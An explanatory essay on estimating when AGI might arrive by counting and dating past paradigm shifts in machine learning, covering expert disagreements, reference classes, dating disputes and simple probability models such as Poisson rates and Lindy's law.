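# Using past gaps between machine learning breakthroughs to forecast the next one

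## The forecast and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters differ on the exact definition. Many forecasts of its arrival extend the recent progress of large neural networks, which companies improve by scaling, or giving a method more computing power and data without changing its basic design. Some forecasters think these methods will stop short of AGI. For them, the date depends on when a new basic method arrives, which a trend line in computing power leaves out. To estimate that wait, several of them list the earlier changes of method in machine learning and use the number of years between one change and the next (the gap) as a guide.

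The length of the wait for a new method matters most to people who doubt that present methods are enough. Let *s* be the probability that scaling is enough, *a* the chance of AGI by some chosen year if it is, and *b* the chance by that year if it isn't. The overall chance is *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*, so a lower *s* gives *b* more weight. Trends in computing power and test scores inform *a*. The value of *b* depends largely on the wait for a new method and the time engineers then need to build it up to full size.

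As an invented example, a forecaster might give scaling a 50% chance of being enough, and an 80% chance of producing AGI by 2035 if it is. The forecaster's overall probability of AGI by 2035 is then 45% if *b* is 10% and 65% if *b* is 50%. For a sceptic who gives scaling only a 10% chance of being enough but keeps the other figures, the same change in *b* raises the overall probability from 17% to 53%.

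In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a common sceptical argument: language models can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm (a new basic method), so it is too far off to worry about. Alexander objects to the last step, because someone can accept the rest and still have no idea how long a new paradigm takes to appear. He argues that the time depends on how much of a new paradigm AGI needs. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks which common ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. If the two split at a recent branch, AGI needs a kind of advance that researchers have made several times, whereas a split near the root would call for a much rarer kind. Alexander doubts that the split will be as far back as neural networks, because the human brain is itself a neural network and already has general intelligence.

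### The techniques in question

Five techniques come up again and again in these arguments.

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes a number to the next layer. Training changes the weights, example by example, until the outputs are right, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers.

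Backpropagation works out which weights to change and by how much. It starts from the error in the network's output and goes backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how much each weight contributed to that error. Each weight then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Convolutional networks suit images because a small grid of weights slides across the picture and responds to the same local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. The network therefore needs far fewer weights than one with a separate connection for every pixel. Later layers combine edges into shapes, and shapes into objects.

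The transformer is a neural network design for sequences such as text. For each word, its attention mechanism scores how relevant the other words in the passage are and blends in information from them according to those scores. The transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, which suits chips that run many calculations in parallel. A large language model, or LLM, is typically a transformer trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

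Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning adds a second stage to an LLM's training. The model writes out its steps on problems with checkable answers, such as those in math or programming, and training rewards the attempts that reach a correct answer. Over many rounds, the model learns to write longer and more useful chains of steps before answering.

### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Optimists about present methods base their case on how regularly those methods have improved. In the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for the current case for scaling. Amodei said he still held a view he had written down in 2017, that new methods don't "matter very much" and that progress comes from a short list of ingredients, chiefly computing power, the quantity and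 breadth of the data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working as training grows. He took reinforcement learning as further confirmation. Other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, and Anthropic had seen the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. He said the existing paradigm "may just be enough" to reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he did not know for sure.

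A smooth curve on tasks with checkable answers is good evidence about those tasks, but it is harder to tell how far the gains carry over to work that is harder to score. Amodei's remaining doubt was about such work, like planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery. He was still almost certain that the gains would carry over, because he already saw it happening.

Yann LeCun, the best-known dissenter within deep learning, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the field (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he regards LLMs as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a startup, AMI. These systems represent their surroundings internally and predict what will happen in them.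 At Sciences Po in Paris in September, LeCun said that LLMs offered no viable path to human-like intelligence and proposed his own design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). LLMs learn mainly to predict the next words in a text, whereas LeCun's design is meant to represent the environment the words describe.

LeCun starts his argument by noting that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without any training for it. He made this comparison in Seoul in October, in remarks that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed from The Korea Herald in *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. He grants that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but claims that most information about the physical world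 is much harder to predict than language.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, wants a bigger change. He thinks AGI will need neural networks combined with symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and symbols that ordinary computer programs also use. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he repeated that pure LLMs will not reach AGI alone. He already held this view when GPT-3 was the model under debate. In an essay from that time, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he put the probability that the field needed a shift at 90%, against 60% for Alexander, who was arguing the other side. Marcus put the probability that the answer would have to include symbol manipulation at 80%, and Alexander put it at 34%.

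Marcus now says that the industry has quietly taken his advice. His evidence is the harness, the conventional software around a model that carries out its requests and controls what information reaches it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that in March Anthropic mistakenly published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop. But a count of lines is a poor measure of where a system's ability comes from, and by Infobae's own account the harness handles permissions, tools and memory while the model supplies the knowledge.

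OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the same kind of disagreement in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 63% under standard conditions and 99% with a special software adapter. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that Astra did so by writing itself compact symbolic notes on how each environment worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this extraordinarily vindicating, but added that success on the test didn't prove AGI and that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. Believers in scaling could also claim the result if Astra learned to write such notes in training. Outsiders know too little about how the system works to settle the matter, which Marcus also complains about.

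Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, stands between these camps. In April 2026 he said that scaling still worked, though a bit less well than before, and that AGI would require several major advances, including continual learning, long-term planning and better memory, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training has finished, as an employee does in the first months of a job. Amodei agrees that models lack it in that form. However, he thinks a model can make up much of the difference by reading a great deal of material when it is used, that increasing the amount it can read is an engineering problem, and that the rest has a good chance of being solved within a year or two. A forecaster has to decide which of them is right before knowing whether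 there is a wait for a breakthrough to estimate.

Much also depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined it as having every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to produce a theory like general relativity, as well as physical skill. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts that definition and concludes that AGI will not arrive this decade. Hassabis has since moved toward an earlier date, and by October he was talking of 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He still listed problems that researchers had to solve first, so a person can evidently believe that AGI needs new ideas and expect it soon anyway.

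The main sources all have a stake in the question. Amodei's company sells language models, LeCun's is developing a rival to them, and Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves.

### What "paradigm" means

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn popularised the modern use of the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, a paradigm is first of all a scientific achievement so impressive that a community of researchers models its further work on it. It shapes their view of which problems are worth solving, which methods are legitimate and what a good solution looks like. Most research, which Kuhn called normal science, then consists of solving puzzles within that framework. As results that don't fit accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the framework, the field enters a crisis, and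 eventually a rival framework replaces the old one. Supporters of the two may struggle even to agree on a standard for comparing them. Astronomers went through such a revolution when they replaced the Earth with the Sun as the centre of the planetary system.

AI forecasters use "paradigm shift" more loosely, usually to mean a change in the basic method by which developers build or train the leading systems. Such a change doesn't require a crisis beforehand, and it rarely discards what came before. A transformer, for example, is still a neural network trained with backpropagation. A paradigm shift in this sense is distinct from scaling. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay on progress from AGI to superintelligence, treats "technological paradigm shifts" as one pathway and the scaling of models and data as another.

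People disagree about how large a change must be to count as a paradigm shift. In his essay from the GPT-3 years, Marcus took up a proposal from Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a postdoctoral researcher at Edinburgh, to write a short description of the current regime and count anything outside it as a shift. Marcus wrote that GPT-3 was not a shift by this test because it was pretty much a bigger GPT-2. A larger system that used a language model as one component, with a separate memory for storing and retrieving statements, would qualify. A reader asked whether a recent transformer with an external memory already did. The software now wrapped around commercial models arguably counts as a paradigm shift by the same test, but Alexander's list of landmark discoveries in the 2026 post omits it.

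### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in the past, used as a starting estimate of how likely it is in a future period. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. Suppose a family moves into an old house and wants to know whether the boiler will fail this winter. The previous owner's records show failures in three of the last fifteen winters, so the base rate is 20%. The family might then raise that estimate because the boiler has started to rattle.

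The arithmetic is simple, but people make mistakes or disagree when choosing the reference class. If all three failures fell within the last five winters, and the family counts only those five, the base rate becomes 60%. If they count every boiler of the same make and age on their street, they get another number, based on more cases that are less like their own. No formula determines the right class, so the family has to weigh the steadier figure from a larger class against the more relevant figure from a narrower one.

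In AI forecasting, the event is a paradigm shift, and the reference class is the set of past shifts the forecaster decides to count. This is harder than forecasting a boiler failure, partly because there are few cases. Alexander's list has six entries for more than seventy years. Researchers can also argue for decades over whether an advance was a new method or an improvement to an old one, whereas a cold house leaves little doubt that the boiler has failed.

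## Which events count as paradigm shifts and how they are dated

In his Astral Codex Ten post of May 2026, Alexander lists what he calls the landmark discoveries that led to modern LLMs. He dates neural networks to the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with at least one layer between input and output) to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer and the LLM to 2017, chatbots and training on human feedback to 2022, and chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before it answers) to 2024.

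Alexander leaves out backpropagation and convolutional networks, and choices like that change the gaps a lot. Suppose "1950s" refers to Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. The gaps are then 9, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, with a mean of 13.2 and a median of 7. Adding backpropagation at 1986 splits the 43-year gap into 19 and 24 years. The mean falls to 11, because adding any event between the first and last lowers it, but the median rises to 8.

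Alexander works from the time since the last shift of a given size, not from the average gap between shifts, so his estimates depend on the date he chooses for that last shift. He counts sixteen years since modern deep learning began. Counting from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known image recognition contest, would give fourteen.

### Tests for entry

People who list paradigm shifts seldom state their criteria, but their choices imply several. The narrowest is a new architecture, meaning a new way of arranging the network's units. *Why This Essay, and Why Now* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had this in mind in February 2026 when he told students at a Stanford hackathon that another architecture was probably out there, as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a sequence one item at a time and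 keeps a running memory of it, and it was the usual design for language before the transformer. Convolutional networks and transformers meet this criterion, but backpropagation and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, do not.

There is some evidence that architecture matters less than this test implies. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a rival design for processing sequences, in hundreds of ways. It ended up performing about as well as the original transformer when trained on the same data. But those researchers knew what performance they had to match, and nobody knows how long the field would have taken to reach it without the transformer.

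Another possible test is whether an event introduced a new training method, which includes backpropagation and o1 but excludes the transformer. Amodei offered a sharper version in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He writes that some innovations only reduce the cost of reaching a given result. For example, a technique that doubles efficiency lets a company reach a given score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei calls this shifting the curve, and he guesses that such gains add up to a factor of about four each year. He uses "shifting the paradigm" for the rarer cases when companies change what they scale up a bit, or add a new type of scaling. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of internet text. In 2024, reinforcement learning on chains of thought became a new focus.

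An outsider can partly check Amodei's version by looking at spending. It works less well before 2020. Nobody was spending millions on scaling in 1986, so the test can't be used to date backpropagation. The transformer is also awkward to classify, because a better design that learns from the same text looks like a very large shift of the curve rather than a new paradigm.

Other lists seem to be based on new capabilities. Alexander's entry for 2022 pairs a training method with chatbots, which were what the public noticed. Laypeople can apply this test most easily, but it doesn't distinguish paradigm shifts from scaling. GPT-3 would pass because it was far better than GPT-2 at learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though, as Marcus objected, it was little more than a bigger GPT-2.

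The test closest to Kuhn's idea of a paradigm is whether most researchers have changed what they work on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and says research is now returning with much bigger computers. According to the newsletter TheSequence, this is a puzzle because almost every frontier model of 2026 still contains a transformer. By Sutskever's account, the field has changed direction twice since 2017, in 2020 and 2025, but someone who counts new architectures would record no change in those years.

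The Freethink essay ties each breakthrough to a new source of data. AlexNet (2012) used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Transformers (2017) made it possible to learn from the text of the web, human feedback (2022) let models learn from people's judgments of text, and reasoning models (2024) learn from programs that can check an answer. The gaps between these four shifts are 5, 5 and 2 years, with a mean of 4. The essay also argues that the underlying mechanisms of all four arguably existed in the 1990s or earlier, and traces the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models to work from 1992. If this is right, the next shift will probably come from old ideas and untapped data, and the essay suggests video and robots as candidates.

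Counts of paradigm shifts become useless at the extremes. The blog post *There's Only One Idea In AI* claims that the field has had just one idea, a way of building deep networks so that the training signal doesn't fade between layers, which leaves no gaps to measure. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) names six "paradigm changes" from a single year, including writing software by describing it to a model. He puts the phrase in quotation marks and presents the items as personally notable, so he probably didn't intend anyone to average the gaps between them.

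### Khoja's three grades

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering brings incremental gains. A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the one that produced OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as the pretrained transformer did.

Khoja and Hiscott then ask how large an advance each missing ability needs. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. They take this as a sign that business as usual will be enough for visual reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on continual learning, and Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough, but probably only a standard one. Because he expects no larger breakthrough to be needed, Khoja gives a 50% chance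 that by the end of 2028 a company will release a model scoring above 95% on his group's definition of AGI.

The grades tell a forecaster which past events to count. If the missing piece is about as big as o1, the forecaster would count advances of that size, which have come more often than advances the size of the transformer. Someone who agrees with LeCun that LLMs are a dead end has to count the rarer, transformer-sized advances instead.

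However, Khoja and Hiscott define the two upper grades mainly by one example each and give no rule for placing AlexNet or human feedback between them. Grading an advance that nobody has made yet is even harder. They report that the best models did only slightly better than chance on a test of whether events in a video were physically possible, and they note that LeCun and others think this ability may need something more fundamental. They still expect that ordinary engineering could bring significant improvement, because they think general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. LeCun's disagreement with the mainstream is about that judgment, and a grading scheme can't settle it.

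### Three dates for each shift

People who agree on which events count as paradigm shifts can still date them differently. The table gives three dates for each of the five shifts that come up most often: when someone first published the core idea, when someone first used it to get a striking result, and when most leading groups in the area had adopted it.

| Shift | First published | First striking demonstration | General adoption |
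|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 (Linnainmaa) | 1986 (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams) | 1987 |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 (Fukushima) | 1989 (LeCun) | 2013 |
| Deep learning revival | 2006 (Hinton and colleagues) | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2013 |
| Transformers | 2014 (attention) | 2017 (transformer) | 2019 |
| Reasoning models | 2022 (chain-of-thought prompting) | 2024 (o1) | 2025 |
| **Gaps in years** | 10, 26, 8, 8 | 3, 23, 5, 7 | 26, 0, 6, 6 |
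| **Mean gap** | 13 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| **Median gap** | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The mean gap is more than a third longer in the publication column than in the other two. The demonstration and adoption columns have the same mean because both span 38 years, but their individual gaps differ. Convolutional networks and the deep learning revival have the same adoption date because they caught on together. Counting them as one event leaves adoption gaps of 26, 6 and 6 years and raises the mean adoption gap to 12.7 years.

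Backpropagation has the messiest history. Control theorists worked out the underlying mathematics in the early 1960s, when they needed to know how a change at one stage of a process affects the final result. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, then a master's student in Finland, described the efficient version, now called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains why the efficiency matters. Working forwards, finding how a network's error depends on each of its *n* weights takes *n* passes through the calculation, one per weight. The reverse mode gets all *n* answers from one forward pass and one backward pass, which together typically take two or three times as much computation as running the network. For a network with a million weights, the reverse mode needs roughly a million times less computation.

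The case for crediting Linnainmaa with starting a revolution in AI is still weak, and the history *backstory of backpropagation* describes his position as "priority but no paternity". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long pressed for earlier researchers to get more credit, notes in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that Linnainmaa didn't refer to neural networks. Linnainmaa wrote the thesis in Finnish and never published it, although a related English paper followed in 1976.

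Paul Werbos has a better claim to have originated backpropagation. He developed the algorithm in 1971, discussed neural networks in his 1974 thesis and then struggled to publish the idea. In the survey, Schmidhuber dates the first application to neural networks to a 1981 paper by Werbos, but in his later *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* he dates it to 1982. In an earlier chronology, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he had dated backpropagation as a whole to "1970 ± a Decade or so", and a more exact date probably can't be justified.

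David Parker then reinvented the method in 1985. The best-known account of backpropagation, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), cites a 1985 paper by LeCun. It showed that as the weights changed, the units between input and output came to represent important features of the task, although nobody had specified those features. Simpler methods such as Rosenblatt's could not create new features in this way. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery, and hardly anyone had appreciated Werbos's work until Parker came across it.

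Cai and Yuan (2020) report in *Who Invented Backpropagation?* that Hinton has said he didn't invent backpropagation. They credit the 1986 paper with the term and its general use in neural networks. Schmidhuber attributes the 1986 result to computers having become 10,000 times faster per dollar since the 1960s. If he is right, the demonstration date depends partly on when the hardware became good enough, and the same may be true of several other entries in the table.

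By mid-1987 backpropagation was the most popular way to train networks with several layers. But neural networks were a minority interest within AI, and many researchers abandoned them during the 1990s. If "general adoption" means adoption by the field as a whole, backpropagation should also be dated to 2013, which leaves only three distinct dates: 2013, 2019 and 2025. These are six years apart, but adoption dates are too rough for the regularity to mean much.

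**Convolutional networks and the deep learning revival.** Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 detected the same local patterns across a whole image, but he didn't train it with backpropagation. In 1989, LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes. Banks later used its descendants to read cheques, while most computer vision researchers still designed features by hand.

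LeCun, Bengio and Hinton date the renewed interest in deep networks to around 2006, in a passage which Schmidhuber quotes in order to dispute. In 2006, Hinton and two colleagues published a method for training a deep network one layer at a time. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever later built AlexNet, a convolutional network, and trained it by backpropagation on more than a million ImageNet pictures, using graphics chips. They didn't use the 2006 method. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. A year later, most entrants used the same kind of network.

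The deep learning revival of 2012 has a weak claim to being a new method. AlexNet had some new ingredients, but it was largely the 1989 convolutional network design with far more data and computing power, which is close to the definition of scaling. Almost everyone still lists it as a paradigm shift because computer vision gave up hand-designed features within about two years.

**Transformers.** In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added an attention mechanism to a translation network, which let it draw on any word of the original sentence while producing each word of the translation. The network still processed the sentence one word at a time. In 2017 a team at Google created the transformer by removing this sequential processing and keeping attention. Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT followed in 2018, so 2019 is a fair adoption date for language research.

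*Five Months in Munich* reports Schmidhuber's claim that he published the first kind of transformer in 1991. Most people trace the design to the 2014 and 2017 papers, but his claim is a good test of the publication column. Replacing 2014 with 1991 gives dates of 1970, 1980, 1991, 2006 and 2022, with gaps of 10, 11, 15 and 16 years. The mean stays at 13 because the endpoints haven't changed, while the median rises from 9 to 13. Each gap is also now longer than the one before, so a forecaster who accepted Schmidhuber's history might conclude that breakthroughs are slowing down.

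**Reasoning models.** In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that LLMs did much better on mathematical word problems when the prompt contained a few examples worked out step by step, with no change to the models themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to produce such steps on its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Amodei considers R1 much less interesting as innovation than the ordinary pretrained model underneath it, because R1 essentially replicated o1. He suspects R1 got so much attention because it was the first model to show users its chain of thought, which o1 kept hidden.

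Someone who dates shifts by their public impact might choose R1. Karpathy puts the shift in 2025, when training on checkable problems became a standard stage in building an LLM, as pretraining had in about 2020 and training on human feedback in about 2022. *2025*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reports that nearly every other major lab offered reasoning in its models by the end of 2025. The earliest and latest dates for reasoning models are only three years apart, compared with seventeen for backpropagation.

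### Diffusion, human feedback and reasoning

This table compares the disputed cases on the four main tests. Some of the answers are debatable, especially those about capabilities.

| Event | New architecture | New training method | New class of capabilities | Change in what most researchers work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | No | Yes | Yes | Only within neural networks |
| Convolutional networks, 1989 | Yes | No | Arguably | No |
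| Deep learning revival, 2012 | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Transformers, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes, after scaling | Yes |
| Diffusion models, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Only within image generation |
| Human feedback, 2022 | No | Yes | Arguably | Partly |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes, on checkable tasks | Yes |

No event passes all four tests, so a forecaster who insisted on all of them would have an empty list.

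Diffusion models generate images. During training, a developer adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Researchers published the idea in 2015, another team got high-quality images from it in 2020, and products that turn a written description into a picture reached the public in 2022. Diffusion was a large change of method by most standards, but Alexander and the Freethink article both leave it out because they trace the development of today's LLMs, and diffusion was not part of that development.

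That reason is less convincing when forecasters use the lists to predict AGI, because nobody knows which methods will lead there, and if sceptics like LeCun are right, LLMs may not. Forecasters should probably count diffusion if they want to know how often AI research produces a powerful new method, but not if they want to know how often the leading general-purpose systems change their basic method. Adding diffusion, dated to 2020, to the five demonstration dates changes the gaps to 3, 23, 5, 3 and 4 years, which lowers the mean from 9.5 to 7.6 and the median from 6 to 4.

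It is less clear whether human feedback counts as a paradigm shift. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the LLM to produce answers the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the idea in 2017, when they used it to train systems that controlled simulated robots and played video games, though Freethink's author thought it first appeared in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. Its striking demonstration was ChatGPT, at the end of 2022.

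For forecasting AGI, the case against counting human feedback as a paradigm shift is stronger than the case for it. Human feedback turned a program for continuing text into an assistant that millions of people could use, but most of the assistant's knowledge and skill was already there after pretraining. In effect, Amodei also leaves it out, since he describes the models of 2020 to 2023 as pretrained models "with a tiny bit of other training on top". The sceptics think LLMs lack some ability, and human feedback mainly made existing abilities easier to use. Adding human feedback at 2022 would give gaps of 3, 23, 5, 5 and 2 years, with a mean of 7.6 again and a median of 5.

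Reasoning models matter most of the three because their date sets the start of the current gap. They pass three of the four tests in the table, as many as the transformer. Amodei argues that they opened a second scaling curve. When he wrote in January 2025, companies were still spending little on the new stage, so raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. They were hurrying to raise it to hundreds of millions and beyond. Review articles from that year, such as *The State Of LLMs 2025*, put reasoning at the centre of the field's progress.

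On the other side, the new stage achieves little unless the pretrained model is already good. The gains were also uneven. Amodei himself described them as large on "certain select, objectively measurable tasks like math" and on reasoning that resembles those tasks. In line with this side of the argument, Khoja grades reasoning models one level below the transformer.

Amodei and Khoja disagree less than their wording suggests. Amodei is describing the kind of change (companies began scaling something new), while Khoja is describing its size. Both can be right if o1 was a fairly small paradigm shift. Amodei called reinforcement learning a new paradigm in 2025 but cited it in 2026 as further evidence that new methods don't matter much, so the label alone is a poor guide to how important a change was.

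A sensible rule is to count reasoning models as a paradigm shift if the breakthrough still needed for AGI seems about as big as o1, and to leave them out if it seems at least as big as the transformer. Continual learning could be either size. Marcus and LeCun clearly think something bigger than o1 is needed, so they can't consistently count o1 to shorten the expected wait. It would be equally inconsistent to leave o1 out and then accept an o1-sized advance as the predicted breakthrough.

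### A strict, an inclusive and a recent list

Three lists cover most of the range of these disagreements, and all of them date each shift by its first striking demonstration. Publication dates work only in hindsight, since nobody reading about a prompting trick in January 2022 could know that it would lead to o1, and the paper behind the next shift may already be out. Adoption dates are too vague to measure gaps of five or six years.

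The strict list has backpropagation, the deep learning revival and the transformer. The inclusive list adds convolutional networks and reasoning models. The recent list starts with the revival, on the view that AI research before 2012 was too small and had too little computing power to be much of a guide to AI research now. The last column gives the open gap, which is the number of years since the latest shift on each list.

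| List | Shifts | Gaps in years | Mean | Median | Open gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1986, 2012, 2017 | 26, 5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 9 |
| Inclusive | 1986, 1989, 2012, 2017, 2024 | 3, 23, 5, 7 | 9.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Recent | 2012, 2017, 2024 | 5, 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The mean gap is the number of years from the first shift to the last, divided by the number of gaps, so the dates in the middle don't affect it. If the revival moves to Alexander's date of 2010, the strict gaps become 24 and 7 years, and the mean is still 15.5. The date of backpropagation is the most disputed in the history and also matters most to the strict mean. Moving it to Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis raises that mean to 23.5 years.

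The strict list has only two gaps, so its median and mean are both 15.5 years, which isn't close to either gap. The 23 years between LeCun's zip code network and AlexNet raise the inclusive list's mean to 9.5 years, while its median is 6. During that gap, in 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM. It later became the standard design for language tasks until the transformer replaced it, so it belongs on the list about as much as convolutional networks do. If the inclusive list also had the LSTM and Hinton's layer-by-layer training of 2006, its gaps would be 3, 8, 9, 6, 5 and 7 years, with a mean of 6.3 and a median of 6.5. The longest gap would then be nine years, the same as the time since Google published the transformer.

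## From past gaps to a probability

On the inclusive list, the mean gap is 9.5 years and the latest shift was two years ago. The chance of another shift by 2029 depends on those two numbers and on whether a long quiet spell makes a shift more likely, less likely or neither. People who reason from past gaps often don't state which of these they assume.

### A constant rate

The constant-rate model, which statisticians call a Poisson process, treats a shift as equally likely in every year, however long ago the last one was. Let *r* be the average number of shifts per year, and divide time into short slices that each have the same small chance of containing a shift. The chance of no shift in *t* years is the product of each slice's chance of containing none. As the slices get shorter, this product approaches e⁻ʳᵗ, where e is about 2.718.

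The strict list has two shifts, in 2012 and 2017, in the forty years since backpropagation, so *r* is one in twenty per year. The chance of at least one shift is then 14% over three years and 39% over ten. Backpropagation is not counted as a shift because the list was chosen to start there, so its date gives no information about the rate.

The nine years since the transformer count as evidence, even though no shift on the strict list has ended them yet. Using only the mean of the finished gaps, 15.5 years, ignores them and gives probabilities that are too high, 18% for three years and 48% for ten.

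In the constant-rate model, the chance of a shift in any year doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. If the rate is one in twenty per year, there is an even chance of a shift within about 14 years, and if nothing has happened by 2035, there will still be an even chance of one within the following 14 years. The model also produces very uneven gaps. When the average gap is twenty years, one in ten is shorter than about two years and one in ten is longer than 46. Gaps as different as 3 and 23 years are therefore no evidence against a constant rate.

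### Lindy's law

Lindy's law starts from only the age of a thing. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the argument behind it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he assumed he was at a random point in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. So there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

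Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The Copernican principle is the idea that observers should not assume they occupy a special place, and Gott extended it to time. He also applied the argument to humanity and estimated, with 95% confidence, that our species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

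The same reasoning gives a formula for any length of time. Suppose something has lasted *T* years so far. If it lasts at least *t* more, its whole life is at least *T* + *t* years, and the observer has arrived in the first *T*/(*T* + *t*) of it. An observer at a random point has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of arriving that early, so this is also the chance of lasting at least *t* more years. Setting *t* equal to *T* gives one half, which is Lindy's law. In AI forecasting, *T* is the length of the open gap so far, and the next paradigm shift ends the gap.

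The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about Lindy's, a delicatessen whose regulars speculated about how long comedians' careers would last. In his version, a career continues *on average* for as long again as it has already lasted. AI forecasters use a slightly different version, Gott's, which gives an even chance of lasting as long again. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the two are incompatible. If the mean remaining time always equals the age, the formula becomes (*T*/(*T* + *t*))², and the median remaining time is only 41% of the age. If the median equals the age, as in Gott's version, the mean is infinite because a small chance of very long waits dominates the average, so forecasters who use that version have to quote medians and percentiles.

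Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% range. He also tested it on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. In *Space Longevity*, he reports a success rate of 94.55% for the leaders, with one case undecided and assuming that none stays in office past the age of 100.

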